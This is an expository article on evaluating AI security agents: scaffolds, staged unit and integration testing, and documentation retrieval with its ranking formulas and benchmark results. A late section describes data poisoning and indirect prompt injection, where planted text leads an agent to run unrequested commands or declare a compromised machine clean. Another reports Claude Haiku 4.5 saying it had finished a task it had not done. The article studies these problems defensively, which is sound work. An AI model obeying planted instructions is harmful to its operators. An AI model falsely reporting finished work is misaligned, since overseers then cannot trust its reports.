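# Evaluating AI Agents on Realistic Security Tasks: Documentation Retrieval and Staged Testing

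## Security tasks, AI agents and two kinds of test

Computer security is the work of protecting software, machines and networks from people who want to read, change or disrupt things without permission. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly tried to automate parts of this work with AI agents. An agent here is a large language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code) that uses tools, receives the results and chooses its next action. Some agents probe systems for weaknesses, some repair code, and some investigate break-ins.

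Two design ideas recur in this field, documentation retrieval and staged testing. In documentation retrieval, the agent searches technical documents during a task, and the relevant passages go into the model's input so that the agent doesn't depend only on what the model retained from training. In staged testing, evaluators try the agent on single steps and then on whole tasks where each step builds on earlier ones. People who use either usually hope to learn something about real systems from a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method), but it is far from obvious that they can.

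### Three kinds of security work

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something the owner did not mean to allow, such as read another customer's records. An exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of the flaw. Many vulnerabilities never get a working exploit, so finding a vulnerability is a different achievement from exploiting it. A shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, lists publicly known vulnerabilities, and each entry is called a CVE.

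Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find out how far an intruder would get. The tester surveys the target, tries to gain a foothold, and then tries to extend it to higher privileges or other machines. Vulnerability analysis means finding a flaw in code, locating the lines responsible, judging how serious it is and often writing the patch. Security operations is the defenders' daily work of watching logs, deciding which alerts matter and reconstructing what happened. Much of that work relies on detection rules, which are stored queries or patterns that a monitoring system applies to incoming log records, raising an alert when a record matches.

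*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers and describes agents for each of these tasks. PentestGPT, a penetration-testing assistant, keeps a tree of open tasks so that the details of individual commands don't disrupt its planning. RepoAudit looks for bugs across a whole code base by tracing how values move between functions, and a separate validator discards bug reports that rely on a code path that could never run. Cognitive SOC (SOC stands for security operations centre) sorts alerts, gathers evidence on them and writes an incident narrative with citations.

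Many tests of offensive agents use the capture-the-flag format from human competitions. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, behind a security puzzle, and a solver proves success by submitting it, which makes scoring simple. However, Nie and colleagues note that these exercises may reward puzzle-solving skills that differ from the skills needed for a real intrusion.

### The model and the scaffold

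A language model on its own takes one prompt and returns one response. A scaffold turns it into an agent by adding software around the model, including prompts, tools, memory and a control loop. The baseline agent in *DefenderBench* (2025), a toolkit for testing agents on security tasks, has a nearly minimal scaffold. The scaffold sends the model an instruction that explains the task, sets the reply format and lists the allowed actions. The model replies with one action. The scaffold carries it out in the test environment, adds the action and its result to the history, and sends the history back to the model. This repeats until the episode ends.

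Larger scaffolds add parts to the same loop. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a reference design with an optional planner that splits the goal into steps, a memory for intermediate results, and a retriever that searches an indexed collection of documents and adds the closest matches to the model's input. The loop stops when the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

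A benchmark score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, and someone who changes both at once can't tell which made the difference. Researchers can separate the two by running the same model without the scaffold. They can also run an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure what it contributes. Ablations of AutoRestTest, which tests web APIs (the calls through which one program uses another), covered three components: its map of dependencies between calls, its model-written input values and its reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues found ablations in 26 of the 100 papers they examined, and a comparison with the model without its scaffold in only 9.

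### Unit tests and integration tests

Staged testing relies on a long-standing distinction in software engineering between unit tests and integration tests. A unit test runs one small piece of a program, often a single function, on inputs the tester has fixed and compares the output with the right answer. An integration test runs several pieces together, because pieces that work alone can fail in combination. For example, if one function calculates a delivery charge in cents and another takes charges in dollars and adds them to an invoice, both can pass their unit tests, but the delivery charge on the invoice will be a hundred times too large.

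For agents, a unit-level task is a test of one step, with every input it needs supplied. In an integration-level task the agent must link several steps and work from its own earlier results, mistakes included. *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a benchmark for agents that do academic research and not security work, puts the difference in symbols. Three modules run in sequence on a question Q. In end-to-end mode, slightly simplified,

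T = π(Q),  E = ρ(Q, T),  R = σ(Q, T, E),

so the final output R inherits whatever went wrong in T or E. In isolated mode the evaluators supply the correct intermediate results, T\* and E\*, and the modules compute

T = π(Q),  E = ρ(Q, T\*),  R = σ(Q, T\*, E\*).

When evaluators supply T\* and E\*, an earlier module can't have caused a bad R. This is an example of ground-truth injection, which means giving the agent the correct result of an earlier stage so that evaluators can test a later stage separately.

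The comparison with software is loose, though. A unit test covers a specific function, but in an agent the same model often performs every step, so the evaluator has to decide which part of the task counts as a "unit". Ordinary functions also usually return the same output for the same input, whereas an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Only 18 of the papers that Nie and colleagues reviewed measured consistency across runs, prompts or configurations.

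"Unit-to-integration" describes a pattern of testing, not a standard protocol, and researchers use different terms for its parts. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists several: Cybench has subtasks, AutoPenBench has milestones, PentestEval has stages, and ExploitBench has a series of progressively stronger capabilities. The paper itself uses checkpoints, which are intermediate results that evaluators score during a longer run. Other work refers to difficulty levels and end-to-end tests.

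"Stage", "checkpoint" and "difficulty level" mean different things. A stage is a unit-level task if evaluators test it separately and supply correct inputs. A checkpoint in an unaided run is not a unit-level task, because reaching it depends on the agent's own earlier work. A difficulty level may be unrelated to the number of steps, since a single step can be very hard. "Partial progress" may therefore refer to quite different measurements in different papers.

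### One detection rule, tested twice

In one example of a defensive task, a company stores a log record each time a program starts on one of its computers, with columns for the time, the machine, the user, the new program and the program that launched it. At unit level, the agent receives this schema (the list of columns and what they hold) and a plain request to find every case last week in which a word processor launched a command shell. The agent writes one query, and the evaluator runs it and compares the rows it returns with the correct ones.

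At integration level the agent instead gets a threat report, several pages of prose on how a group of intruders works, and has to turn it into a working detection rule. It must pick out behaviour that would leave a trace, work out which of the company's logs would hold that trace, find the schema and write a query. Then it has to run the query, notice that it also matches harmless automation in the accounts department, narrow it, and save the result in a format that the monitoring system accepts. The evaluator applies the finished rule to logs that mix the attack with ordinary activity, and computes recall and precision. Recall is the share of attack events that the rule catches, so a rule with low recall misses intruders. Precision is the share of its alerts that point to real attacks, and when it is low, analysts have to deal with many false alarms.

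An agent could write flawless queries and still fail at this. Suppose it builds the rule around the internet address that the report gives for the intruders' server. The query would run and match the records of the old attack, but the rule would no longer detect the intruders once they changed servers. The mistake is in choosing what to look for, which the agent didn't have to do in the unit-level test because the request already specified it.

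Published systems fall at various points between these two. Nie and colleagues describe one in which the model drafts and generalises intrusion-detection rules from vulnerability reports, attack samples and existing rules, while assessment and deployment happen outside the model. This system is nearer to the unit end, which doesn't make it less useful to a defender, but a good result would be little evidence that the model could run the whole process.

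### From a step to a real system

Three questions about an agent are easily confused: whether it can do a single step, whether it can do the whole task in a test environment, and whether it can do the whole task on a real system. An answer to one is weaker evidence about the others than it seems.

An agent can fail a whole task without lacking the ability being tested. Shao and colleagues built a task to test whether an agent can retain a piece of information and reuse it after 2, 8 or 20 intermediate actions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash looked poor at reuse when judged by end-to-end success, which means reaching the final goal from the starting information alone. But the checkpoint records showed that in many of the failed runs the model had never found the information. When it did find it, it generally finished the task. With the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, much of the failure shifted to the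 steps after the information was found.

A correct answer can also be misleading. Nie and colleagues point out that an agent may reach it through brittle tool use or invented reasoning, which a final score would not reveal.

Test environments also vary widely in how closely they resemble real systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Cyber* is open-source software for building security evaluations, which the institute has used for tasks ranging from basic capture-the-flag challenges to simulated company networks and critical infrastructure. Evaluators can use it to create variants of a task, such as versions with different prompts. It also encourages them to verify that the task can be solved, which is necessary because failure on an impossible task doesn't measure an agent's ability.

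Even a good simulation leaves out many features of production work. Nie and colleagues list incomplete machine inventories, noisy logs, old systems, legal limits on what anyone may touch, and people who must approve changes. A technically correct detection rule may never be used if it doesn't fit the way the analysts work.

### What a hundred papers built and measured

The same survey gives a rough picture of the field. Nie and colleagues kept 48 of 108 search results, followed citations in both directions until they had 144 candidates, and ended with 100 papers from January 2023 to March 2026. They left out work that exists only as a preprint, and so missed much of the newest material in this fast-moving field. They also recorded only what each paper explicitly describes, so some of the shares below may be too low.

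| Feature of the paper | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Agent with a modular pipeline | 91% |
| Model that both plans and acts | 88% |
| Fully autonomous workflow | 95% |
| Documentation retrieval | 38% |
| Separate critic or verifier role | 15% |
| Success or completion as a measure | 51% |
| Number of steps as a measure | 21% |
| Tool-call accuracy as a measure | 1% |
| Comparison with humans | 12% |
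| Fully real-world test data | 36% |
| Real components mixed with constructed ones | 47% |

An agent made up of a planner, an executor and a reporter has obvious components for unit-level tests. But only one paper, on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real web vulnerabilities, reports tool-call accuracy, which measures whether the agent picked the right tool and used it correctly. The survey has no category for staged testing, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. Some papers do score parts of the work separately. BountyBench, for example, draws on real bug-bounty cases and has different tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching a flaw.

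In the 36% figure, "real-world data" covers real vulnerabilities, applications, code repositories and malware, whether or not the agent worked on a live system. CVE-Bench is included, although its agents attack reproductions of web applications inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage. The figure therefore mostly reflects how realistic the test environments are, and much less how agents perform outside them.

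Documentation retrieval is also a broad label. It covers API references and tool manuals as well as vulnerability reports and published exploit write-ups, which provide a very different kind of help. According to the survey's lists, only eight of the 38 papers in this group include an ablation of any kind, so the other 30 report no experiment that removes a component, such as the documentation lookup.

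## How an agent finds and uses documentation

A language model's knowledge of a tool ends with its training data, but the tool keeps changing. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) checked 100 Python files that models had written for quickly changing libraries and found at least one import error in 84 of them. The most common mistake, about 41% of the 228 errors, was importing a real component from the wrong place in the library. A programmer could avoid many of these errors by checking the current manual, and documentation retrieval is meant to let an agent do the same.

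### Collecting, dividing and indexing

An agent that operates a vulnerability scanner through the scanner's API may need to look up how to pause a scan. Someone has to collect the documentation first. For *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote a crawler that gathered the official pages for 1,017 functions in four less common Python libraries. Each page had a description, a list of parameters and example code.

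Those pages were short enough to index whole, but longer documents have to be split into passages. Mu, Hu and colleagues explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) that passages blur their main point if they are too long and lose their meaning if they are too short. *CortexCTI* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a lookup system for threat intelligence (what defenders know about attackers and their methods) that splits reports at clause boundaries into passages of 200 to 900 characters. The system also stores each passage's exact position in the original so that an agent can go back and check the context.

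An index for word matching records which passages contain each word. An index for search by meaning stores an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever scores the passages against each query and returns the best few, often five.

### Ranking by words and by meaning

BM25 is the standard formula for word matching:

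BM25(q, d) = Σₜ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / ( f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L) )

IDF(t) = ln( 1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5) )

Here q is the query, d is a passage, and the sum runs over the words t in the query. f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, |d| is the length of the passage in words, and L is the average length of all passages. N is the number of passages, and n(t) is the number that contain t. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is therefore large for rare words. In a collection of 1,000 passages, a word found in two of them has an IDF of about 6.0, and a word found in 500 has about 0.7.

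The constant k₁, usually between 1.2 and 2, limits how much repeating a term raises a passage's score. With k₁ = 1.5 and a passage of average length, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, ten occurrences multiply it by about 2.2, and the factor never exceeds 2.5. The constant b, usually 0.75, sets how heavily the formula penalises long passages.

Word matching is good at exact names, such as those of functions and error codes. But it can't connect a request to "halt" a scan with a page about how to "pause" one. *GrepSeek* (2026), which trains agents to search text with command-line tools, lists this sensitivity to wording among the method's limits. Embeddings offer a way round it. The retriever embeds the query as well, and compares the two lists of numbers by cosine similarity:

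cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / ( √(Σᵢ uᵢ²) · √(Σᵢ vᵢ²) )

In this formula, u is the embedding of the query, v is the embedding of the passage, and uᵢ and vᵢ are their i-th numbers. One embedding model that Chen and colleagues used, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, produces 3,072 numbers per text. Because the formula divides by the lengths of the two vectors, the result depends only on their directions. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

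The evidence is mixed on whether search by meaning works better than word matching. In most of the tests by Chen and colleagues, BM25, a word-matching method, put the right page in the top five for 72% to 94% of tasks, compared with 21% to 72% for the better of two embedding models, which search by meaning. However, each page contained the example the researchers had used to build the task, which favours word matching. When they used a different example, for 133 functions of one library, BM25 did about as well as the better embedding model.

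Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared pattern matching with embedding search in working agents, using 116 questions about long chat histories. Pattern matching scored higher for every pairing of model and scaffold when the results went straight into the model's input. When the scaffold instead wrote the results to a file that the agent had to open, embedding search scored higher in five of the ten pairings. With pattern matching, the score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 fell from 93.1% to 55.2% when the results moved to a file, so how results reach the model can matter as much as how they are ranked. The study tested chat histories rather than documentation, but *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), which tests retrieval for coding agents, also found that no family of methods was best throughout.

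Some systems combine the rankings by meaning and by words. CortexCTI scores each of its reference records by adding 1/(60 + rank) from both lists, so a record ranked second by meaning and first by words scores 1/62 + 1/61, or about 0.033.

### Scoring the search

Two common measures need only the rank rᵢ of the first correct passage for each of Q test queries. Hit@5 is the share of queries whose correct passage is in the top five, and mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rᵢ:

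Hit@5 = (number of queries with rᵢ ≤ 5) / Q

MRR = (1/Q) · Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

Three invented queries about the scanner's API show how they differ.

| Query | Rank of the correct passage | In the top five? | 1/rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a running scan | 1 | yes | 1.000 |
| List findings by severity | 3 | yes | 0.333 |
| Renew an expired access token | 8 | no | 0.125 |

Hit@5 is 2/3, or about 0.67, and MRR is (1 + 0.333 + 0.125)/3, or about 0.49. If the scaffold gives the agent only the top five passages, the agent never sees the page on access tokens, and counting that query as zero lowers MRR to 0.44. Both metrics measure only the search, and a model can still misuse a page that ranks first.

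### From the passage to a working call

Once the best passages are in its input, the agent writes the call and the scaffold runs it. If the call fails, the error message can be a good second query, because it often contains the exact name of what failed.

Majdoub and colleagues built a loop of this kind for Python libraries. One component identifies the libraries a task needs and collects their documentation, a second writes the code, and a third compiles it and corrects what fails. Across 300 tasks and five models, the loop produced 38.1% to 54.6% fewer library errors than asking the model directly. This reduction measures the effect of the whole loop, including the compiler's error messages, which would have helped even without documentation. However, the team's ablation found that each component contributed.

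### Fixed search and search that the agent controls

In the simplest design, the scaffold searches once, before the model starts to write. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to investigate break-ins, with logs in place of documentation. The system uses prepared queries to reduce the logs to summaries, embeds the summaries, and finds those nearest to the analyst's question. The model then has to answer from that evidence or state that it is insufficient. Without the retrieval step, the logs didn't fit into the model's input and the model missed all of the attackers' infrastructure.

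A single search takes little compute and is easy to test, but its results depend on the first query. If an investigator learns halfway through that a second machine matters, the input may not include evidence about that machine.

The alternative is to make search one of the agent's actions. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, in *SoK: Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe this as a loop. At step t, the agent has a memory Mₜ, which starts with the user's question, and it chooses an action aₜ from a policy π(aₜ | Mₜ). It can search with a new query, reason, use another tool or stop. If it searches, it adds the result oₜ to its memory, so Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {oₜ}, and can use that result to write the next query. When the agent stops, the model writes its answer from the final memory.

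*Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) measured how much this control helps an agent find the files that a bug report concerns, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The fixed baselines used the whole bug report as one query, and they had an advantage because the evaluators kept only the correct files from their top ten results. A small agent that wrote its own queries and searched in a single round still beat BM25 by 8.2 and 16.5 points on two benchmarks, and a stronger retriever by 2.2 and 4.5. Further rounds raised the scores again, while the average number of search calls rose only from 2.00 to 2.06. Much of the benefit seems to come from writing shorter, more specific queries.

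For whole programming tasks, the gains are uneven. In *BeyondSWE*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave Codex with GPT-5.4 a prompt that encouraged web search, and its average score rose from 48.5 to 56.7. The gain was 19.4 points on problems that require scientific knowledge, but only 4.2 on adapting code to a new version of a library, where official documentation ought to help most. These gains may not be due to search alone, because the prompt changed along with the amount of searching.

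An agent that is allowed to search documentation may not do so. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 real coding sessions. API references accounted for 1.3% of the agents' interactions with documentation, while instruction files and the agents' own notes accounted for 60.5%. Only 7.5% of lookups followed a failure. The study covered files in the project but not websites, so it probably undercounts API references. Still, agents may consult documentation after an error less often than diagrams of these systems suggest.

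### Passages and structured sources

Sometimes an agent can look up a fact in a structured source instead of reading prose documentation. A database schema lists the tables and columns, so the agent can find a column's name there. A language server, the program behind a code editor's autocomplete, can report which parameters a function takes in the installed code. Both give exact answers to narrow questions, but neither explains when to use a function.

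Threat intelligence suits structured lookup because its main catalogues already refer to one another. Many CVE entries name the general type of weakness behind the flaw, which has its own entry in a second catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A text search for the weakness behind a given CVE may return several similar-sounding descriptions, whereas following the link returns the weakness recorded for that CVE. CortexCTI stores each link as a triple (u, ℓ, v) of a source record, a relation type and a target record, and a lookup returns every v that relation ℓ connects to u. It holds 6,044 records from four catalogues, 7,097 links, and passages from 321 reports by security companies.

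Cheng and colleagues tested CortexCTI on 691 questions from CTIConnect, a benchmark that some of them had built. Four of its nine tasks require finding linked records, two require matching a description to a catalogue entry, and three require synthesizing several reports. The control loop, model, temperature and 20-step limit stayed the same throughout. The baseline agent had a command shell and the same data in plain files. The CortexCTI agent had seven tools for searching and following links, plus a playbook of written instructions for each family of tasks.

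GPT-5.4's average score rose from 0.609 to 0.832, and three other models gained between 0.18 and 0.26. Claude Haiku 4.5's tool calls per question fell from 12.3 to 5.5, while GPT-5.4 made about 3.8 in both conditions. But the playbooks and tools were added together, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the links. Further runs with GPT-5.4 on 150 of the questions separate these effects.

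| What the agent had | Linking | Matching | Synthesis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and plain files | 0.511 | 0.512 | 0.829 | 0.617 |
| Shell, files and text search | 0.538 | 0.519 | 0.843 | 0.635 |
| Shell, files, text search and link lookup | 0.744 | 0.527 | 0.808 | 0.717 |
| All seven tools, no playbooks | 0.764 | 0.544 | 0.802 | 0.728 |
| Shell and files, with playbooks | 0.699 | 0.644 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
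| All seven tools and playbooks | 0.923 | 0.635 | 0.855 | 0.836 |

Text search barely helped with the linking questions, whereas link lookup raised F1 by another 0.206. This is strong evidence that link lookup helps with structured records when the answer is itself a recorded link, but weak evidence that it helps elsewhere, since it hardly changed the matching scores. The differences in the synthesis column are all smaller than 0.06, the average gap per answer between the scores from the language model that graded the syntheses and those from two human experts.

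The playbook result is perhaps more surprising. An agent with only a shell and written advice on how to search reached the same overall score as an agent with all seven tools and no advice. Part of the advice concerned the benchmark's answer format, but an agent given that part alone scored only 0.630.

### Where the lookup goes wrong

The simplest failure is that the search doesn't return the page the agent needs. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one of their models, failed 11.8% of tasks only because the right page wasn't among the five that the search returned, and it solved them once it had the page. In security, a gap in the collection can also be mistaken for the absence of a threat. Cheng and colleagues warn that an empty result in CortexCTI may just mean that nobody has added the latest reports yet.

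A page for the wrong version is harder to notice because the search appears to have worked. In the *BeyondSWE* case studies, some agents failed to turn what they found into changes compatible with the installed version. Instruction files inside a project also go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which agents followed an outdated rule to represent money as floating-point numbers, although the existing code used whole cents.

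Error messages don't always reveal outdated instructions either. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes an outdated test command that ran no tests and therefore appeared to pass. An outdated scanner command could similarly check no machines and report no vulnerabilities.

Near matches can mislead a model even when the right page is present. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the correct function was starts_with, but the search also returned ends_with, and the model chose that instead. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) studied this problem in general question answering. They kept the correct passage in a long input and varied the share of the other passages that were on topic but didn't contain the answer. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, 58% of the total loss in accuracy occurred as that share rose from zero to 10%.

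Their explanation uses attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of its input. The attention left for the correct passage is roughly

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p) · a + p · b + c)

where a is the pull of the other passages if all of them are harmless, b is their pull if all are misleading, and c is the pull of the rest of the input. Because b is much larger than a, a small p already dominates the sum. With invented values a = 1, b = 50 and c = 0, attention falls from 0.50 to 0.14 at p = 0.1, and then only to 0.02 at p = 1. Removing half of the misleading passages would therefore achieve little, and a retriever that returns more passages "to be safe" may do harm.

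Models also ignore correct passages. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, gave 11 older models a description of a recent change to a Python function, with or without the full documentation. They ran the programs that tried to use the updated function, and on average 42.6% worked without the documentation and 66.4% with it. Some of the other programs used the old function, even though the current one was in the prompt. In the CortexCTI experiment, the baseline agent with GPT-5.4 failed 212 linking questions, but it never found the right record in only 24% of those failures. Better ranking can't fix the 47% in which the record was in a tool's output but the agent never picked out the answer, or the 22% in which it picked out the answer but left it out of its final reply.

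The last failure is data poisoning, described by Mu and colleagues, in which an attacker deliberately plants false text in the document collection. To work, the text must resemble the expected query closely enough for the retriever to return it and be persuasive enough to override what the model already knows. In a related attack, indirect prompt injection, the planted text contains instructions to the model. Because the model receives its operator's instructions and the retrieved passages as one stretch of text, it may follow the planted instructions. As a result, a chatbot might give a wrong answer, but an agent with tools could run a command its operator never requested or declare a compromised machine clean.

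Security agents are unusually exposed to planted text because attackers write some of the material these agents read. An agent investigating a break-in reads log entries and files that the intruder may have created, and a penetration-testing agent reads the target's own pages. Good retrieval doesn't protect against this, because a planted page that fits the query well will rank high. Mu and colleagues list defences such as controlling access to the collection and filtering hostile text before it reaches the model. Stored source positions like those in CortexCTI let an analyst trace a claim to its source report, but they confirm only that the report contains those words.

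## What documentation changes in single tasks

An agent's work may not improve even when its search returns the right page. Evaluators can measure how much the documents help by giving a model the same unit-level task with and without them. In security, researchers have done this for writing cryptographic code and writing queries that search programs for vulnerabilities.

### Twelve security functions in Java

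Java's standard library has functions for encryption, digital signatures and secure connections. A program can compile and run while using them in ways that protect very little, for example by encrypting data with a key that anyone can read in the source code. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reference material prevents such misuse. It took its tasks and list of errors from *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2024), which found misuse in about 70% of the programs that ChatGPT wrote.

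The 12 tasks each cover a different security function. Nine concern cryptography, such as turning a password into an encryption key, and three concern secure connections, such as checking that a server is the intended one. Each task had three wordings, and each model wrote 30 programs per wording in each of 11 conditions. That makes 12 × 3 × 30 = 1,080 programs per model and condition, and 23,760 in all. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model, and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off.

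In the baseline condition, the model received only the task. A second condition added a short instruction to write secure, modern code. In four more, a retriever searched 2,954 passages and added the best five to the prompt. One retriever was BM25, which matches words, and the other three used different embedding models. Another condition supplied passages the first author picked by hand, and the last four limited the search to one type of source.

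The team called a program valid if it compiled and used the required API. An automatic checker then looked for misuse, and the first author also reviewed every valid program. With N programs, V of them valid and M of those containing misuse, the study reports

validity = V / N,  misuse = M / V,  joint yield = (V − M) / N.

Joint yield matters because a model could lower its misuse rate by failing to produce valid programs for the hardest tasks. With no added guidance, Llama wrote 973 valid programs, of which 569 (58.5%) misused a security API, and its joint yield was 37.4%. GPT-5.5 wrote 1,019 valid programs, of which 373 (36.6%) contained misuse, and its joint yield was 59.8%.

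The errors were concentrated in a few tasks. Neither model misused the functions for digital signatures or for encryption with a public key. But every valid program that Llama wrote for six of the other tasks contained an error. Lu and colleagues think this happens because the request states the goal but not the security decisions. For instance, a request to derive a key from a password doesn't mention that the program needs an unpredictable salt (a value mixed with the password) and enough rounds of computation to slow down guessing.

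Every kind of guidance lowered the misuse rate, by very different amounts.

| Added to the task | Change for Llama-3.3-70B (points) | Change for GPT-5.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write secure code | −5.2 | −18.9 |
| Passages found by BM25 | −7.9 | −23.4 |
| Passages found with Jina embeddings | −32.7 | −31.0 |
| Passages found with Qwen embeddings | −30.7 | −22.4 |
| Passages found with OpenAI embeddings | −29.0 | −29.2 |
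| Passages picked by hand | −37.0 | −27.5 |

In the first row, a few sentences of instruction with no technical content removed about half of GPT-5.5's misuse, so the passages may have helped this model partly by reminding it that security mattered. Llama seems to have needed the technical content, since it barely responded to the instruction but improved a great deal with passages from embedding search.

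The study also shows that a better search score doesn't guarantee safer code. Measured against the hand-picked passages, the OpenAI embeddings had the highest Hit@5, at 91.7%, compared with 86.1% for the Jina embeddings and 50.0% for BM25. Yet both models misused the APIs least with the Jina embeddings, which returned the most varied mix of sources, while about three quarters of BM25's results came from the official developer guides.

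### Reference pages, guides, examples and warnings

The four conditions that limited the search to one source all used the Qwen embeddings.

| Source searched | Passages | Llama: misuse | Llama: joint yield | GPT-5.5: misuse | GPT-5.5: joint yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.5% | 37.4% | 36.6% | 59.8% |
| API reference pages | 1,269 | 45.7% | 46.3% | 23.1% | 75.6% |
| Official developer guides | 1,645 | 39.4% | 48.4% | 14.0% | 85.6% |
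| Code examples | 20 | 21.4% | 76.7% | 10.5% | 89.5% |
| Misuse patterns | 13 | 29.5% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 94.1% |
| Whole collection | 2,954 | 27.8% | 70.3% | 14.2% | 85.8% |

API reference pages, which are what most people mean by documentation, helped least. They describe what a function accepts, which can include insecure settings, whereas a complete example already contains secure choices that the model can copy. Reference pages also lowered the share of valid programs Llama produced from 90.1% to 85.3%, and guides lowered it to 79.9%.

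In earlier work on ordinary programming, Chen and colleagues similarly found that documentation raised models' performance with less common Python libraries by 83% to 220%, and that example code helped more than descriptions or parameter lists.

The ranking of sources in the Java study is uncertain. Lu and colleagues estimated the error by repeatedly resampling the 12 functions and their wordings. When they compared each single source with the whole collection, only the 95% interval for GPT-5.5 with misuse patterns excluded zero (a change of −14.2 points, interval −30.6 to −1.6). Even with thousands of programs, twelve functions are too few to establish whether examples generally work better than guides.

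The perfect score for misuse patterns also needs careful interpretation. Each pattern is a short note that describes an error, its consequence and how to avoid it. The notes came from the same work by Mousavi and colleagues that defined the 13 types of error being scored. There were also 13 notes, and every search returned five of them, so GPT-5.5 had, in effect, seen much of the marking scheme. Its 1,016 valid programs without a detected error show that it can avoid mistakes named in advance, which is useful. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show that it would avoid others.

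The code examples are a fairer test because nobody wrote them for these tasks, but the team had screened them and removed any with known misuse. A company that indexes its own old code would have no assurance that it was free of such examples.

### Secure code that stops working

In the Java study, a valid program only had to compile and call the right API, so it could count as a success without doing its job. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, used a benchmark of 119 tasks in five programming languages that tests both function and security. When they gave four open-weight models relevant entries from the Common Weakness Enumeration, the average security score rose and the functional score fell.

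One task asked for a function that stores a user's preferred languages in a web header. Without guidance, a model did not check for text that would add extra header lines. With the retrieved entries, it added the check but allowed only one language, so the function rejected ordinary lists of languages. Four of its five attempts failed this way, although a benchmark that tested only security would have recorded an improvement.

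A task description may be a poor search query for security work. The request for the header function, for example, doesn't mention the weakness the code could introduce. Al Mamun and Uddin's system, SecGent, therefore has a model draft a plausible insecure solution and adds the draft to the search query. It also searches a version of the catalogue rewritten in programmers' vocabulary and reranks the results. These steps raised the share of correct catalogue entries found in the top five from 47.1% to 89.1%. Every retriever in the Java study used the plain task description as its query, so a better query might have improved those results too.

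### An API newer than the model

Java's security functions appear many times in models' training data, so the Java study mostly measures whether documents can correct bad habits learned there. An API that appeared after training tests something different, and the clearest evidence on this comes from office software, not security. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson gave nine models 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, such as creating a shared calendar and inviting colleagues to an event. The agents wrote code that called each service's API, and they could see the responses.

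Each model attempted every task three times in each of three conditions: with no documentation, with the specification for the relevant service (3,200 to 10,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes), and with the specifications for all four services (about 22,300 tokens). The scaffold placed the specifications directly in the prompt, which separates the value of having them from the difficulty of finding them.

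The benchmark compares the service's database before and after the run. Suppose that task τ has m(τ) requirements, and the agent meets s(τ) of them. If the agent changes anything it shouldn't have, s(τ) becomes zero. A task passes only if s(τ) = m(τ), and the overall score is

Score = Σ s(τ) / Σ m(τ).

Tasks with many requirements weigh more in the score, which counts requirements met, than in the pass rate, which counts tasks passed. In an invented example, two small tasks have one requirement each and a large task has ten. An agent that fails both small tasks and meets nine of the large task's requirements passes no tasks and scores 9/12. If documentation lets it pass both small tasks but it meets only seven of the large task's requirements, it passes two of the three tasks and still scores 9/12.

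With the relevant documentation, the pass rate rose by 7.0 points but the score rose by only 2.4, and Pysklo and colleagues put the probability that the score gain was real at 73%. They conclude that documentation helps agents finish simpler tasks and does less for tasks with many requirements. Another possible explanation is that agents made more unwanted changes in the large tasks, since one such change erases all partial credit. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the two totals alone.

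Documentation helped most where the API was new. Box released an API for Hubs, its feature for organising shared content, in July 2025, after the training data of most of the tested models ended. The relevant documentation raised scores by 19.0 points on Hub tasks, compared with 3.4 on other Box tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2, the strongest model without documentation, gained 31.9 points on Hub tasks and lost 1.0 on other Box tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, however, gained almost nothing on Hub tasks.

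In one run without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to organise research files in a Box hub. It tried Collections, a different Box feature, received empty responses and then reported that it had finished. With the documentation, it created the hub, added the files and checked the contents. A security agent that made the same mistake with an unfamiliar scanner might report a scan that never ran.

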